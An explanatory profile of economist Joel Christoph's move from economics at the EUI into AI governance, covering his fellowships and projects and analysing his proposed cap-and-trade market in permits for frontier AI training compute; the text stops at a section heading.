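# Joel Christoph: from economics at the European University Institute to AI governance

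## How did Joel Christoph come from economics to AI governance?

Joel Christoph, also known as Joël Naoki Christoph, is a French-Japanese economist who works on the governance of advanced artificial intelligence. He did doctoral research at the European University Institute (EUI) near Florence and is now a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy. His main published proposal is a market in permits for the computing power that AI developers use.

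The EUI is a postgraduate university that European governments founded by treaty in 1972. Its researchers work in economics, law, history and the political and social sciences, and many are writing doctorates.

AI governance, the field Christoph moved into, covers the laws, institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use AI. Much of the work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Economists in the field study how these systems affect wages, inequality and growth, and why rival companies and governments skimp on precautions that would benefit them all.

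Safety research is a good example because much of its benefit is a global public good. That benefit reaches every country, whether or not the country paid, and one country's use of it leaves no less for the rest. Suppose ten countries each consider spending €4 million on making AI systems safer, and each national programme is worth €1 million to every one of the ten, including the country that pays for it. If all ten pay, each spends €4 million and gets €10 million of benefit. But whatever the others do, a country's own €4 million brings it only €1 million, so a country deciding alone does best by paying nothing and benefiting from the others' work. All ten countries reason the same way, so none of them does the research.

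Economists call this free-riding. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, they look for ways around it by designing rules under which self-interested parties produce a desired result. In the example, a treaty that charged every non-payer more than €3 million would be enough, because paying would then be cheaper, though somebody would still have to check who had paid.

Checks on AI often focus on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run their systems, measured in operations or chip-hours. Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking, allocating or limiting the compute it needs. Compute is easier to oversee than algorithms, which can be sent by email, because advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and they sit in large data centres that use a lot of electricity.

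### Degrees and the doctorate

Christoph's biographies don't include the years of his degrees. The fullest early account is his entry in *Bretton Woods 2.0 Fellows*, from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank where he was in the 2023 cohort of fellows. By then he had economics degrees from University College London (a bachelor's), the Barcelona School of Economics and the EUI (both master's), and was a PhD researcher at the EUI. The European Leadership Network, a London security network of European politicians, diplomats and officers, also lists political science studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but not among his degrees. While at Tsinghua, he was a Young Ambassador for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American foreign-policy institute, and a youth delegate to the United Nations climate conference. The Atlantic Council lists a research position at Carnegie,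 which may be the same role.

At the EUI in Florence, Christoph helped organise the Macroeconomics Working Group and was a representative of the doctoral researchers. He also led the Florence Hub of the Global Shapers, a network for young people, according to the World Economic Forum's *Joel N. Christoph*. According to Harvard Kennedy School, his funding came from French, EUI and Japan-IMF scholarships, the last of which Japan finances through the International Monetary Fund.

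It is unclear whether Christoph finished his doctorate. Harvard Kennedy School, where he is a fellow, describes him as a "PhD researcher". *Joel Christoph*, a 2026 profile from Globethics, a Geneva foundation that promotes ethics in higher education, says he "holds graduate degrees in economics" from the EUI and Barcelona. That could include a PhD, but it fits equally well with the two master's degrees he already had in 2023, and someone with a new doctorate would ordinarily mention it. The European Leadership Network's *Joël Christoph*, which is newer than the biography that includes his Tsinghua period, does not mention the EUI.

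The European University Institute's *Researchers Guide 2017 2018* required economics researchers to live in Florence for four years, unless they had special permission, and to present a complete paper of thesis-chapter quality in their third or fourth year. Christoph had an EUI master's degree by 2023, so he probably started in 2022 or earlier, and his four years would then have ended by the summer of 2026. However, doctorates often overrun, and the rules may have changed since 2017.

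None of these institutions gives a thesis title, a supervisor or a defence date. Thesis writers at the European University Institute (EUI) submit a form stating the title, the defence date and whether the thesis is for a PhD or a master's, and they can authorise open publication in Cadmus, the institute's research repository. A Cadmus entry for a PhD thesis would settle whether Christoph completed the doctorate. Without one, the description that fits every biography is an economist with a master's degree from the EUI who did doctoral research there.

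### From power grids to existential risk

In 2023 AI was still a minor part of Christoph's record. The Atlantic Council's biography put his work in energy and economics first. As a consultant for the World Bank, he had modelled how the world might finance the decarbonisation of electricity grids, and he had co-founded and managed Endeema, a German start-up that made software for renewable energy. Harvard Kennedy School's biography adds consulting for the International Energy Agency, through which mainly rich, oil-importing countries coordinate energy policy. The Atlantic Council does not mention that job, which may have come later or just been left out. The evidence for both consultancies comes from biographies on other organisations' sites. Christoph probably supplied the wording, and they give no contract dates or report titles.

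The fellowship was about economic institutions. It is named after Bretton Woods, the New Hampshire resort where the Allied governments agreed in 1944 to set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The Atlantic Council wanted young economists to rethink the system that grew out of that meeting. None of the six other fellows in Christoph's 2023 cohort had AI in their biography. They included a former adviser to the governor of Slovakia's central bank, a macro-finance researcher from an institute under India's finance ministry, and a specialist on the environmental effects of sanctions on Iran.

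The Atlantic Council listed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute among the places where Christoph had done research. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until Oxford closed it in 2024, studied existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. GovAI began inside that institute and became independent in 2021. The Atlantic Council put only a comma between the two names, so it could mean one post or two. Harvard Kennedy School has since mentioned fellowships at both.

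Globethics specifies that Christoph's position at GovAI was a Summer Fellowship but gives no year. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022), fellows are early in their careers and spend three months on a research project in AI governance. They come from many disciplines, and some use the fellowship to try subjects entirely new to them. If the Atlantic Council was referring to this fellowship, Christoph held it in 2023 at the latest. None of the biographies names his project or his supervisor. The fellowship is the earliest post in his record that was specifically about governing AI, so the subject of his project would show whether he drew on his economics from the start.

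Christoph's work in economics overlapped with his work on AI, and for a time a wider interest in catastrophic risks connected the two. His European Leadership Network biography lists projects for the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research on such risks, and for Nuclear Nonproliferation Education and Research. The network published the biography when he joined New European Voices on Existential Risk, its group for younger people. According to the biography, he hoped to speak regularly with policymakers and contribute practical solutions. By then he was also a Dahrendorf Fellow at Oxford, a post that the Atlantic Council also lists in its 2023 entry. Neither organisation describes what he worked on as a fellow.

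The Atlantic Council also mentions a smaller part of his background, the Internet Society and the NextGen programme of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN is the standard example of "multi-stakeholder" governance, in which companies, engineers, governments and users' groups make policy together. Christoph later named multi-stakeholder models among his interests in AI, and he may have first encountered them there.

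### A summer at ERA

Christoph was also on the staff of the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. Nandini Shiralkar, then an engineering student at Cambridge, founded the programme in 2021 as the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), and it later became the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). In the summer of 2023 it brought 31 fellows, chosen from more than 600 applicants, to the city for eight weeks of research, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023). Each fellow had a mentor, usually a senior researcher in the subject, and a research manager who helped refine the project and keep it moving.

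In a forum post of 27 July, ERA (2023) listed Christoph as its research manager for "Miscellaneous & Meta". The research managers played a large part in choosing the fellows, shaped the application process for their own subject and met the fellows every week. ERA's website still lists Christoph among its previous research managers.

When the programme was still called CERI, Aldred (2022), in *Miscellaneous & Meta X-Risk Overview*, introduced the stream as a place for projects that did not fit neatly under AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk or extreme climate change. That year its fellows studied institutions for governing outer space, how political systems could take account of future generations, and cooperation and conflict between AI systems. In 2023 AI governance had a separate manager, Moritz von Knebel. Christoph's job at ERA was therefore in general existential risk, like his Swiss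 and nuclear work, rather than in AI governance.

Christoph is not listed as a fellow in any ERA record. He does not appear among the 2022 talks listed in Aldred (2022), *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)*, or in ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. He is also absent from ERA's *Our Fellows*, an undated list that is probably from summer 2024, since it has only AI topics and ERA turned to AI that year. He could still have been a fellow in 2021, which these lists do not cover, or in 2022, for which they include only fellows who gave talks. However, his biographies do not mention ERA, even as an employer.

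### His reasons for working on AI

Christoph explained his motives in *Joel Christoph*, an undated profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. He mentions his research for the Atlantic Council, so the profile dates from 2023 or later, when he had probably already done his first work on AI governance. His statement is therefore better evidence of what he had come to believe than of what first drew him to the field.

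Christoph calls the development of advanced AI "one of the most important challenges facing humanity in the coming decades". He thinks it could help solve global problems but could also pose existential risks if developers neglect safety. He wants advanced AI to stay under human control and serve broadly shared ethical principles, and he commits his career to research and policy toward that goal. These positions are common among people who work on AI risk. He does not argue for them in the profile or say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

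Christoph writes that his work on reforming the Bretton Woods institutions made him more aware of how hard it is for countries to cooperate on new technologies. He asks what international agreements and organisations AI might need, and suggests that partnerships between governments and companies could carry out joint research, set standards, monitor developers and enforce rules. He also expects economic incentives and intellectual property law to be "crucial levers".

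It is a plausible route from one subject to the other, but he leaves most of the comparison to the reader. He does not say which features of the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank an AI body should copy, or which of their failures it should avoid. An important difference is that the Fund and the Bank have money to lend, which gives governments that need loans a reason to accept conditions. A body that only inspected AI developers would have nothing comparable to offer. This is the free-rider problem again, and it is harder here because the states that expect to lead in AI, whose participation matters most, may also gain the most by staying out. Christoph is at least right to focus on incentives, and he later tried to address this problem by proposing compute permits.

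His other interests in the profile include the connection between AI and nuclear risk, planning for scenarios in which AI transforms society, and ways of making societies more resilient to AI-related disruption. On the economic side, he lists incentives for research and development, effects on jobs and inequality, and the theory of economic growth under transformative AI. He argues that AI safety research must rest on an understanding of social and economic realities. An economist would have something to add there, in a field with many computer scientists, although at this stage he had only planned the work and had no results to report.

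### Further posts in AI governance

Christoph's later biographies lead with AI. The World Economic Forum describes his research as the economics of frontier AI governance and mentions the World Bank and the International Energy Agency only as places where he once held research positions. Several shorter engagements were part of his move to AI governance, though their order is hard to establish.

Christoph also did research with PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from the natural and social sciences into AI safety. Lawfare's *Joel Christoph*, a brief author's note on the American law and security site, lists PIBBSS, GovAI and the Future of Humanity Institute as places where he "previously researched". The note gives no dates or topic, and his longer biographies omit PIBBSS. Globethics reports that he did policy research for the Future of Life Institute, which also has a profile of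 him on its site, but doesn't name the work. Harvard Kennedy School adds that he has led Effective Thesis, which helps students choose research topics that matter for the world's larger problems.

The post most focused on law was at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation that studies how law should deal with advanced AI. LawAI's page *Joel Christoph* lists him as a Winter Research Fellow in EU law. He studied how implementing the European Union's AI Act might influence technical standards, companies' compliance strategies and regulation outside the Union. LawAI doesn't date the fellowship, and Harvard Kennedy School, Globethics and the World Economic Forum don't mention it. The work concerned whether rules that one large market adopts for itself can change what developers do elsewhere without a treaty or the consent of every government. He had raised a similar question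 about international institutions, but this one starts from an existing law.

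## What does Christoph do now, and with whom?

Christoph's profile at the European Leadership Network gives his title as "Fellow, Harvard Kennedy School", but that fellowship has probably ended. He was one of 17 Technology and Human Rights Fellows for 2025–26 at the school's Carr-Ryan Center. According to the center's *Technology and Human Rights Fellowship*, all terms run from 1 September to 30 June, and he is not among the 15 fellows listed for 2026–27. The network's profile links to reports from 30 July 2026, a month after that term ended, but the biography above the links may be older. He could have another post at Harvard, but none of his biographies mentions one.

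Two other fellowships are more likely to be current. According to *Joel Naoki Christoph*, a page that the Austrian non-profit Salzburg Global last updated on 6 March 2026, he is a fellow at the School of Government of the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA) in Jakarta. He is also an Ethical AI Governance Fellow for 2026 at Globethics, and that title suggests the post lasts until the end of the year. The ERIA fellowship has no published end date, so it may have ended since March.

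Salzburg Global also describes him as a PhD researcher at the EUI, working on ways to oversee compute that give companies and governments a reason to cooperate. His doctorate was therefore probably unfinished in March 2026. Reports from that July still list him as "Mr", while many colleagues in the same lists are "Dr".

### Algorithmic inevitability

The Harvard fellowship was unpaid and mostly remote. Fellows met online twice a month and came to campus once a semester. The fellowship's directors are Mathias Risse, a political philosopher who heads the Carr-Ryan Center, and Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Christoph's cohort included Matt Cagle, a technology lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, and the journalist Nicholas Shaxson, but there is no record of joint work with either.

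According to Harvard Kennedy School, Christoph's project is about when relying on AI platforms becomes so advantageous that opting out is no longer a real choice, a point he calls algorithmic inevitability. He takes the economic side of the argument from Zuboff, who describes surveillance capitalism as a system in which companies collect data from people's everyday use of connected devices, mostly in secret, and profit by predicting and steering their behavior. He takes from Risse the idea of epistemic rights, which are human rights concerning what people can know and what others may know about them.

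Christoph's own contribution concerns timing. He expects data extraction, predictive control and market incentives to reinforce one another in finance, work and public communication. More data improves predictions, better predictions make it easier to influence people, and the profits pay for collecting more data.

Harvard's summary of the project has no worked example, but a simple loan market shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 people each borrow €10,000 for a year. Eighty are safe borrowers with a 2% chance of default, and twenty are risky ones with a 12% chance. If a default costs the lender the whole loan and the lender can't tell the two groups apart, it must charge each borrower €400 to cover expected losses. The lender then introduces an AI score based on bank and phone records, and safe borrowers who share their data pay only €200.

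At first, a safe borrower who values her privacy can refuse to share her data by paying an extra €200. But each safe borrower who accepts leaves a riskier group behind. Once sixty have accepted, the lender has to charge the remaining forty people €700 each. If she is the last safe borrower to refuse, she pays about €1,150, nearly six times what she would pay if she shared her data. The lender also learns from the repayments of everyone who accepted, which improves its score. Rival lenders without a score attract the risky borrowers, so these lenders have to start collecting data too. The lender can also influence how its customers live, for example by telling them which spending habits would improve their score.

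The price at which opting out stops being a real choice is hard to determine, because an extra €500 that only annoys one borrower could be a month's food for another. Christoph planned to compare policies and to interview regulators, technologists and leaders of civil society groups. The interviews could help him find points at which governments can still intervene. To locate the tipping point, he would also need figures on what people pay when they opt out, which are not part of the published plan.

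He proposes several remedies, starting with a fiduciary duty for AI systems, which is a legal duty to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. This could stop a lender from using a borrower's data to work out the highest rate she would tolerate. But the duty is an awkward fit for a lender, who is the other party to the deal and not her adviser. It would be much better suited to an AI assistant that chooses a loan for her.

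Data portability would make it easier for the borrower to change lenders, because she could take her repayment record to a rival. It wouldn't help someone who wants no lender to have the data. It could even hurt her, because if sharing becomes easier, more safe borrowers will do it and refusing will put her at a greater disadvantage.

The most direct remedy is financial support for people who opt out. In the example, a government could pay the lender enough to offer everyone the €200 price. This would cost €20,000 at any stage, because the payment covers the extra defaults expected from the twenty risky borrowers. That comes to €1,000 per person while twenty safe borrowers are still refusing, but €20,000 to protect one person's choice when only one is left. Christoph therefore has good reason to look for early opportunities to intervene.

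Christoph is more moderate than Zuboff, who argues that a society cannot have both surveillance capitalism and democracy. He wants rules that let citizens keep the benefits of the technology without giving up their autonomy. In the loan market, safe borrowers benefit by saving €200 when they share their data. But a risky borrower's price rises from €400 to as much as €1,200, so anyone writing rules for this market must also decide how much safe borrowers should pay towards other people's risks.

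Christoph planned to publish a peer-reviewed article, a policy brief for the Carr-Ryan Center and a free toolkit for policymakers. None appears to be out as of December 2026, five months after the fellowship year ended. Journals often take longer than five months to publish an article, but the brief and the toolkit did not depend on a journal.

### Rules for Europe, Southeast Asia and public services

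At LawAI, Christoph studied the influence of the EU's AI Act abroad. The Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, and they may find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere than to follow two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It should be strongest for rules on how developers train and test a model, because they usually sell the same model worldwide. It should be weaker for rules on on-screen labels, which developers can easily show only to users in Europe.

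At ERIA, Christoph studies AI and the digital economy as "regional public goods", according to Globethics. ERIA is an international research institute that advises governments in Southeast and East Asia, and ERIA (2025) presents its new School of Government as a hub for regional public policy. A regional public good is like a global one, except that its benefits stay mostly within a group of neighbouring countries. Common safety standards or a shared register of AI accidents would be better candidates than AI services, which don't qualify because a company can refuse customers who don't pay. Free-riding may also be easier to prevent among a few neighbours than worldwide, because each member's contribution is easier to see. None of Christoph's biographies mentions a paper from this fellowship.

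His Globethics project is called "Participatory AI Assurance for High-Impact Public Services in Plural Societies". Assurance means checks that give outsiders good grounds to trust a system. Algorithmic inevitability concerns services that people could leave if they accepted some loss, but someone who depends on a state benefit often can't leave, and so needs a way to challenge the system while still relying on it.

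Christoph proposes a toolkit with three elements. One is a set of clear triggers for compulsory independent review, audits or redress. If a city used AI to detect benefit fraud, for instance, the trigger could be the system's ability to stop someone's payments. Another is a formal role for civil society groups, community representatives and, where relevant, religious organisations, which could report harm and contest decisions. A tenants' association or a mosque there might notice that the system keeps flagging one neighbourhood long before any single claimant could prove it.

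The last element is a set of tools that make it easier for agencies and suppliers to follow the rules than to avoid them. A standard audit form or a ready-made contract clause might do this. This part is closest to Christoph's economics because it relies more on officials' self-interest than on their goodwill. The project summary doesn't address the hardest question, which is who gets to speak for a community, especially in a religiously mixed society where a recognised leader may not represent women, dissenters or non-believers. Christoph wrote the summary as a proposal ("I would develop"). The intended results are a short policy brief and an implementation note, with examples from Southeast Asia and Europe.

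### The NATO reports

Christoph also works on international security. On 30 July 2026, the European Leadership Network and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network published three reports on cooperation between NATO and four partners: Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. NATO's science programme paid for the research. Rishi Paul and Dongkeun Lee, one from each network, are named at the top of all three reports online. The reports draw on discussions in expert working groups, whose members endorsed the full texts in a personal capacity.

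Christoph was in two of the three groups, as a researcher for the European Leadership Network. That network lists all three reports under his name, but the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Institutional cooperation between NATO and IP4* (2026) does not list him in its working group. The Asia-Pacific network's web page for that report does name him, but the list there matches the membership of a different group and was probably copied by mistake.

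He was a member of the 14-person group behind the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Managing cross-theatre escalation* (2026), which does not discuss AI. Nobumasa Akiyama of Hitotsubashi University chaired the group, which worked through two imaginary crises. In one, Chinese military exercises around Taiwan gradually turn into a blockade of merchant shipping. In the other, Russia breaks through in Ukraine with North Korean help, and North Korea then tests its neighbours. The group concluded that a crisis spreads between regions largely because of how governments interpret events. They may see a joint plan where two adversaries are only taking advantage of the same moment, and escalate for no reason. They may also dismiss real coordination as coincidence. The group recommends agreeing in advance on warning signs, ways to consult one another and ways for an opponent to back down without humiliation.

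AI does come up in the other report Christoph worked on, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *State-to-state cooperation between NATO and IP4 member states* (2026). Maria Rost Rublee of the University of Melbourne chaired this group, which also had 14 members. Three of the report's 14 recommendations mention AI. The group wants governments to monitor the seas with AI, which could find ships that hide their movements. It also proposes a joint programme that would use AI to identify pathogens quickly and speed up the design of treatments, partly because a biological weapon is less useful if its victims can soon be treated. Finally, it recommends using AI to detect networks that buy civilian goods for weapons programmes.

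In all of these proposals, AI is a tool for security, and the group does not discuss how to govern frontier AI. There is no record of which passages Christoph contributed. He endorsed the full text, including some bold ideas from outside his field, such as political talks on NATO membership for Japan and South Korea. The institutional report, which he did not work on, does not cover AI.

He also still works on nuclear risk. According to the European Leadership Network, he takes part in working groups of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, and works with survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. The network also says he coordinates a graduate programme on existential risks, but does not name the programme.

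### Organisations and collaborators

Harvard, the European Leadership Network and the World Economic Forum call Christoph the founder of 10Billion.org, while Globethics calls him a co-founder. They variously describe it as a movement, an initiative and a cooperation network for global public goods. None of them mentions a project, publication, budget or other member, so they give no evidence of what it has done.

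Only Harvard's biography connects Christoph with Effective Thesis. Harvard writes that he "led" it but gives no job title or dates. The unnamed graduate programme could be related, since Effective Thesis also works with students, but neither organisation says so.

The evidence is much better for the book he edited with Hans Köchler, an Austrian philosopher and president of the International Progress Organization in Vienna. Both names are on the cover of *Responsibility in International Relations* (2024), and the University of St Andrews lists them as editors in its record of one chapter, *Responsibility from the Moral to the Political* (2023). The book collects papers from a meeting in Vienna on 21 September 2023. A photograph in the International Progress Organization's *The Imperial Roundtable* (2023) shows Christoph sitting beside Köchler as a member of the academic team.

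The contributors came from 13 countries, including China, India, Serbia and the United States. According to the introduction, powerful states have often justified using force by claiming a "responsibility to protect" other countries' people, and then refused to answer for the results. The book deals with how to hold the strongest states to rules they helped write. It is not about AI, but any international AI body would face the same problem.

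It is unclear who founded the Equiano Institute, which works on AI safety and governance in Africa. Globethics and the World Economic Forum call Christoph a co-founder. *Jonas Kgomo*, a profile from the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism, calls Kgomo "the founder and director". The best early evidence is *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa*, an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. It lists Christoph first in a team of four, then Kgomo and the machine-learning researchers Claude Formanek and JJ Balisanyuka-Smith, and gives none of them the title of founder.

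Kgomo wrote every progress update on the appeal and answered the donors' questions, and Christoph does not appear in the discussion. Most likely, Kgomo started and ran the institute and Christoph belonged to the original team. Many people would call that co-founding, so "co-founder" is a fair description. Harvard's statement that Christoph "led" the institute is harder to support, and there is no sign that he works there now.

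The institute asked for $120,000 on Manifund and raised $2,450. One potential donor, Anton Makiievskyi, thought training African researchers was the goal most likely to matter, but suspected that scholarships would achieve it better than a new laboratory. Kgomo replied that training was a central part of the plan and that grassroots research groups had already worked well in Africa.

After a month, Kgomo reported more than 40 researchers and five projects. A later update mentions a fellowship on AI governance and alignment, training for United Nations diplomats, and papers at academic conferences, including NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning. All the researchers were still volunteers at that point.

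## How would Christoph's market in compute permits work, and what stands against it?

In a short World Economic Forum article from February 2026, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposed that governments limit the compute available for the riskiest training runs and make developers buy permits to use it. He argues that the voluntary safety commitments hundreds of companies have signed have not changed those companies' incentives. He models his proposal on the European Union's carbon market.

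### The carbon market

Since 2005, power stations and factories in the EU have had to hand over a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Under this system, called cap-and-trade, the EU limits the number of permits and companies can trade them. Suppose a permit costs €50. A factory that can avoid a tonne of emissions for €20 will do so and sell its spare permit. A factory whose cheapest cut would cost €80 will buy that permit instead. Emissions fall by a tonne at the lower cost, and the regulator doesn't need to know either factory's costs.

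In the EU's carbon market, governments initially handed out more permits than companies needed, and by 2007 the price was close to zero. The EU later tightened the cap, and Christoph writes that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. That matches the European Commission's figure for power stations and factories between 2005 and 2023. The Commission reported a fall of about 50% by 2024. Government subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed to the fall, as did the 2008 recession, which cut industrial output.

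### From compute to permits

Christoph thinks compute would be even easier to regulate than carbon, because cloud providers already log and bill its use by the chip-hour. Compute is also easier to measure than an AI model's abilities, since judging those is partly subjective.

The regulator would first define which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and "related signals of capability". Christoph doesn't suggest a specific compute threshold. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard, about five times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The regulator would then cap the total compute for such runs over a set period and issue permits, at least partly by auction.

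A developer would need more permits per unit of compute the riskier its system was judged to be. Independent evaluators would assess its safeguards and the danger of misuse, and their findings would set a risk multiplier. Christoph doesn't write a formula, but his description amounts to this:

permits needed = compute × risk multiplier

In an invented example, a regulator issues 80 permits, and developers A and B each want to train with 40 units of compute. A has good safeguards and a multiplier of 0.75, so it needs 30 permits. B has a multiplier of 1.5 and needs 60. Together they are ten permits short. B could shrink its training run or improve its safeguards. If the improvements cut its multiplier to 1.25, B needs 50 permits and the total is 80. At $2 million a permit, B saves $20 million, so it gains if the improvements cost less than that.

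The saving depends on the size of the run. A developer training with 4 units would save only $2 million from the same improvement. The scheme therefore gives the largest developers the strongest incentive to improve their safeguards, but good safeguards may cost a small developer more than the permits they save.

Christoph wants the regulator to audit developers at random, rather than police every run in real time, and to impose escalating penalties so that complying costs less than cheating. If B hid enough compute to avoid buying ten permits, and audits caught one such case in ten, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to outweigh the expected gain.

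Auctioning all 80 permits would raise $160 million. Christoph would spend the revenue on audit capacity, testing facilities and safety-related public goods in countries that lack them. Groups of countries could also recognise one another's audits, so developers wouldn't have to repeat them. He hopes this would help countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, many of which depend on a few foreign suppliers and can't afford to build everything themselves.

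The revenue also partly addresses free-riding, because it gives poorer countries a reason to join. The United States and China would have much less reason to join, since most of the money would come from their developers. Either government could run its own auction and keep the money, or stay out and attract training runs displaced by the cap.

Belfield proposes a stronger incentive of letting only countries with approved AI regulation import the most advanced chips. But that could push excluded countries to make their own. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that American export controls have already led China to invest more in its chip industry.

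### What the cap would limit

If B keeps improving until both developers have a multiplier of 0.75, the 80 permits will cover about 107 units of compute (80 ÷ 0.75), a third more than the two developers used before. The cap therefore limits compute weighted by risk, and total compute can grow as the multipliers fall. Christoph's article doesn't discuss this.

It could be worthwhile, because developers would have to become safer before they could expand. But it keeps risk under the cap only if the multipliers are right. If the evaluators score both developers at 0.75 when the correct figure is 1.5, those 107 units amount to 160 units of weighted risk, twice what the regulator intended.

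A different problem arises if the developers can't get more chips. With 80 units of compute and multipliers of 0.75, they need only 60 permits. Twenty are left over, so the permit price collapses, as it did in the early carbon market, and further safeguards no longer save money. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap as the multipliers fell.

A minimum multiplier would at least cap total compute. If Christoph's multiplier could never fall below 0.75, the 80 permits in the example could cover at most 107 units. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) uses a similar safeguard in a measure of risk that scales a model's training compute by how autonomously it can act and how far it reaches into other systems. A powerful model in a sealed test environment would have almost no reach and could count as harmless, so the measure sets a minimum reach score for any model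 above a capability threshold.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much stricter approach, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training, along with dangerous AI research, until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. A hard limit is safer unless evaluators can judge safeguards reliably, in which case Christoph's market has the advantage of paying developers to improve them.

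*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) provides some support for rewarding safety. The economist Li Gan modelled a laboratory that initially puts 50% of its compute into making AI more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. In the model's baseline, halving the compute for capability research slows progress by only about 29%, so a cap on training may achieve less than it appears to.

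Moving compute from customers to safety research does more. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, doing this early lowers the chance to 51%. Cutting capability research as well lowers it by less than one further percentage point, even under the best such rule Gan tested.

The probabilities come from a scenario rather than a forecast. The case for cutting capability research is stronger when a laboratory devotes more of its compute to that research, and Gan notes that one frontier laboratory appears to do so, judging by its accounts. The model also differs from Christoph's scheme, in which the multiplier rewards evaluation, security and deployment safeguards, not safety research as such. Extending the discount to safety research would be risky because, as Gan points out, such research is hard to tell from capability research and can itself make AI more capable.

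### Compute as a measure of danger

Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and presents permits as one layer of regulation, alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses of AI. The month before the article appeared, he called for a right to appeal high-stakes decisions made with AI, in a written response to a study of human resilience (Christoph, 2026). That right would cover harms that permits can't prevent, such as a wrongly refused benefit.

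Belfield defends compute as a stand-in for danger because governments can check it before training begins, while they often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A high threshold also exempts most of the industry, because only a few companies can afford the largest runs. But Belfield concedes that big advances in algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case.

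Ball, who wrote before Christoph's article and criticises compute governance in general, thinks algorithms are already improving too fast for it to work. He puts the gains in efficiency at about 400% a year, which means a model that takes 40 units of compute to train this year will take 8 next year. This is the biggest weakness in the carbon analogy, because a unit of compute produces more capability every year, while a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about as much warming as it did in 2005. To hold capability steady in the example, the regulator would have to cut the cap from 80 permits to 16 within a year. The right size for the cut would depend on methods that developers keep secret, so the regulator would have to estimate it.

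Thresholds have the same problem. *Certified Safe* (2024) estimated that training a model with capabilities at the regulatory threshold cost more than $150 million, and projected that the cost would fall to $1 million by 2028. A regulator that left the threshold unchanged would miss capable new models. If it kept lowering the threshold, it would soon be regulating universities and small companies, and the scheme would lose the narrow focus that Belfield values.

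Christoph argues that a market avoids the rigidity of detailed rules. It does so for how developers reduce their risk, but the threshold, the cap and the multipliers are still rules that somebody has to keep up to date. His "signals of capability" could help by extending the scheme to a powerful model that needed little compute, but they would also bring back the subjective judgments he wanted to avoid.

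Training compute can also be a poor measure of a system's abilities. Ball notes that many existing thresholds failed to cover the first reasoning models, which developers made by training earlier models further. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that capability and risk increasingly depend on the software around a model and on the compute used to run it. Christoph's permits cover only training, so a developer could train a modest model, use a lot of compute to run it, and need few permits or none.

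Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that met a high standard of care, and certification would protect those developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Like Christoph's permits, this rewards safety without requiring a particular method. It doesn't depend on measuring compute, but it has no cap, so it wouldn't limit the industry's total risk.

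### Split workloads and surveillance

Christoph mentions that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold. If permits applied only to runs of 10 units or more, a developer could divide a 40-unit run into five jobs of 8 units at different data centres. The regulator could count related jobs together, but it would first have to discover the connection. Ball observes that developers can already train modestly sophisticated models on scattered computers. Splitting is a greater threat to the scheme just below the frontier than at it, because the largest runs are much harder to hide. Belfield estimates that the largest run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

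Catching people who split their work takes more monitoring, which adds to Christoph's other worry, that governments could use the scheme to spy on private innovation. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024), who set out the general case for compute governance, also discuss its dangers for privacy and the concentration of power. Ball objects to monitoring devices built into chips. He argues that they would at least be a government-mandated security hole, and at worst would let the government watch every AI computation. They might also drive users to an underground market.

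Counting compute doesn't have to be so intrusive. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell training a model from running one, and providers already know how much compute each customer uses. Belfield describes a random audit in which an inspector sends a coded challenge to a chip. A late reply suggests the chip is busy with an undeclared run, but the inspector learns nothing about the content of the work.

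Checks between rival countries are harder, because neither side will trust the other's records. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of governments or companies. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that checks on AI development in data centres could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort to build and install special hardware. The technology is still at an early stage. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, proposes a design that could be added quickly to existing data centres and asks other researchers whether they agree.

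A national permit scheme could start sooner by using billing records and ordinary inspections. The multiplier would still raise privacy problems, because evaluators would need to examine a developer's models and security, which are among its most valuable secrets.

### The comparison with banks

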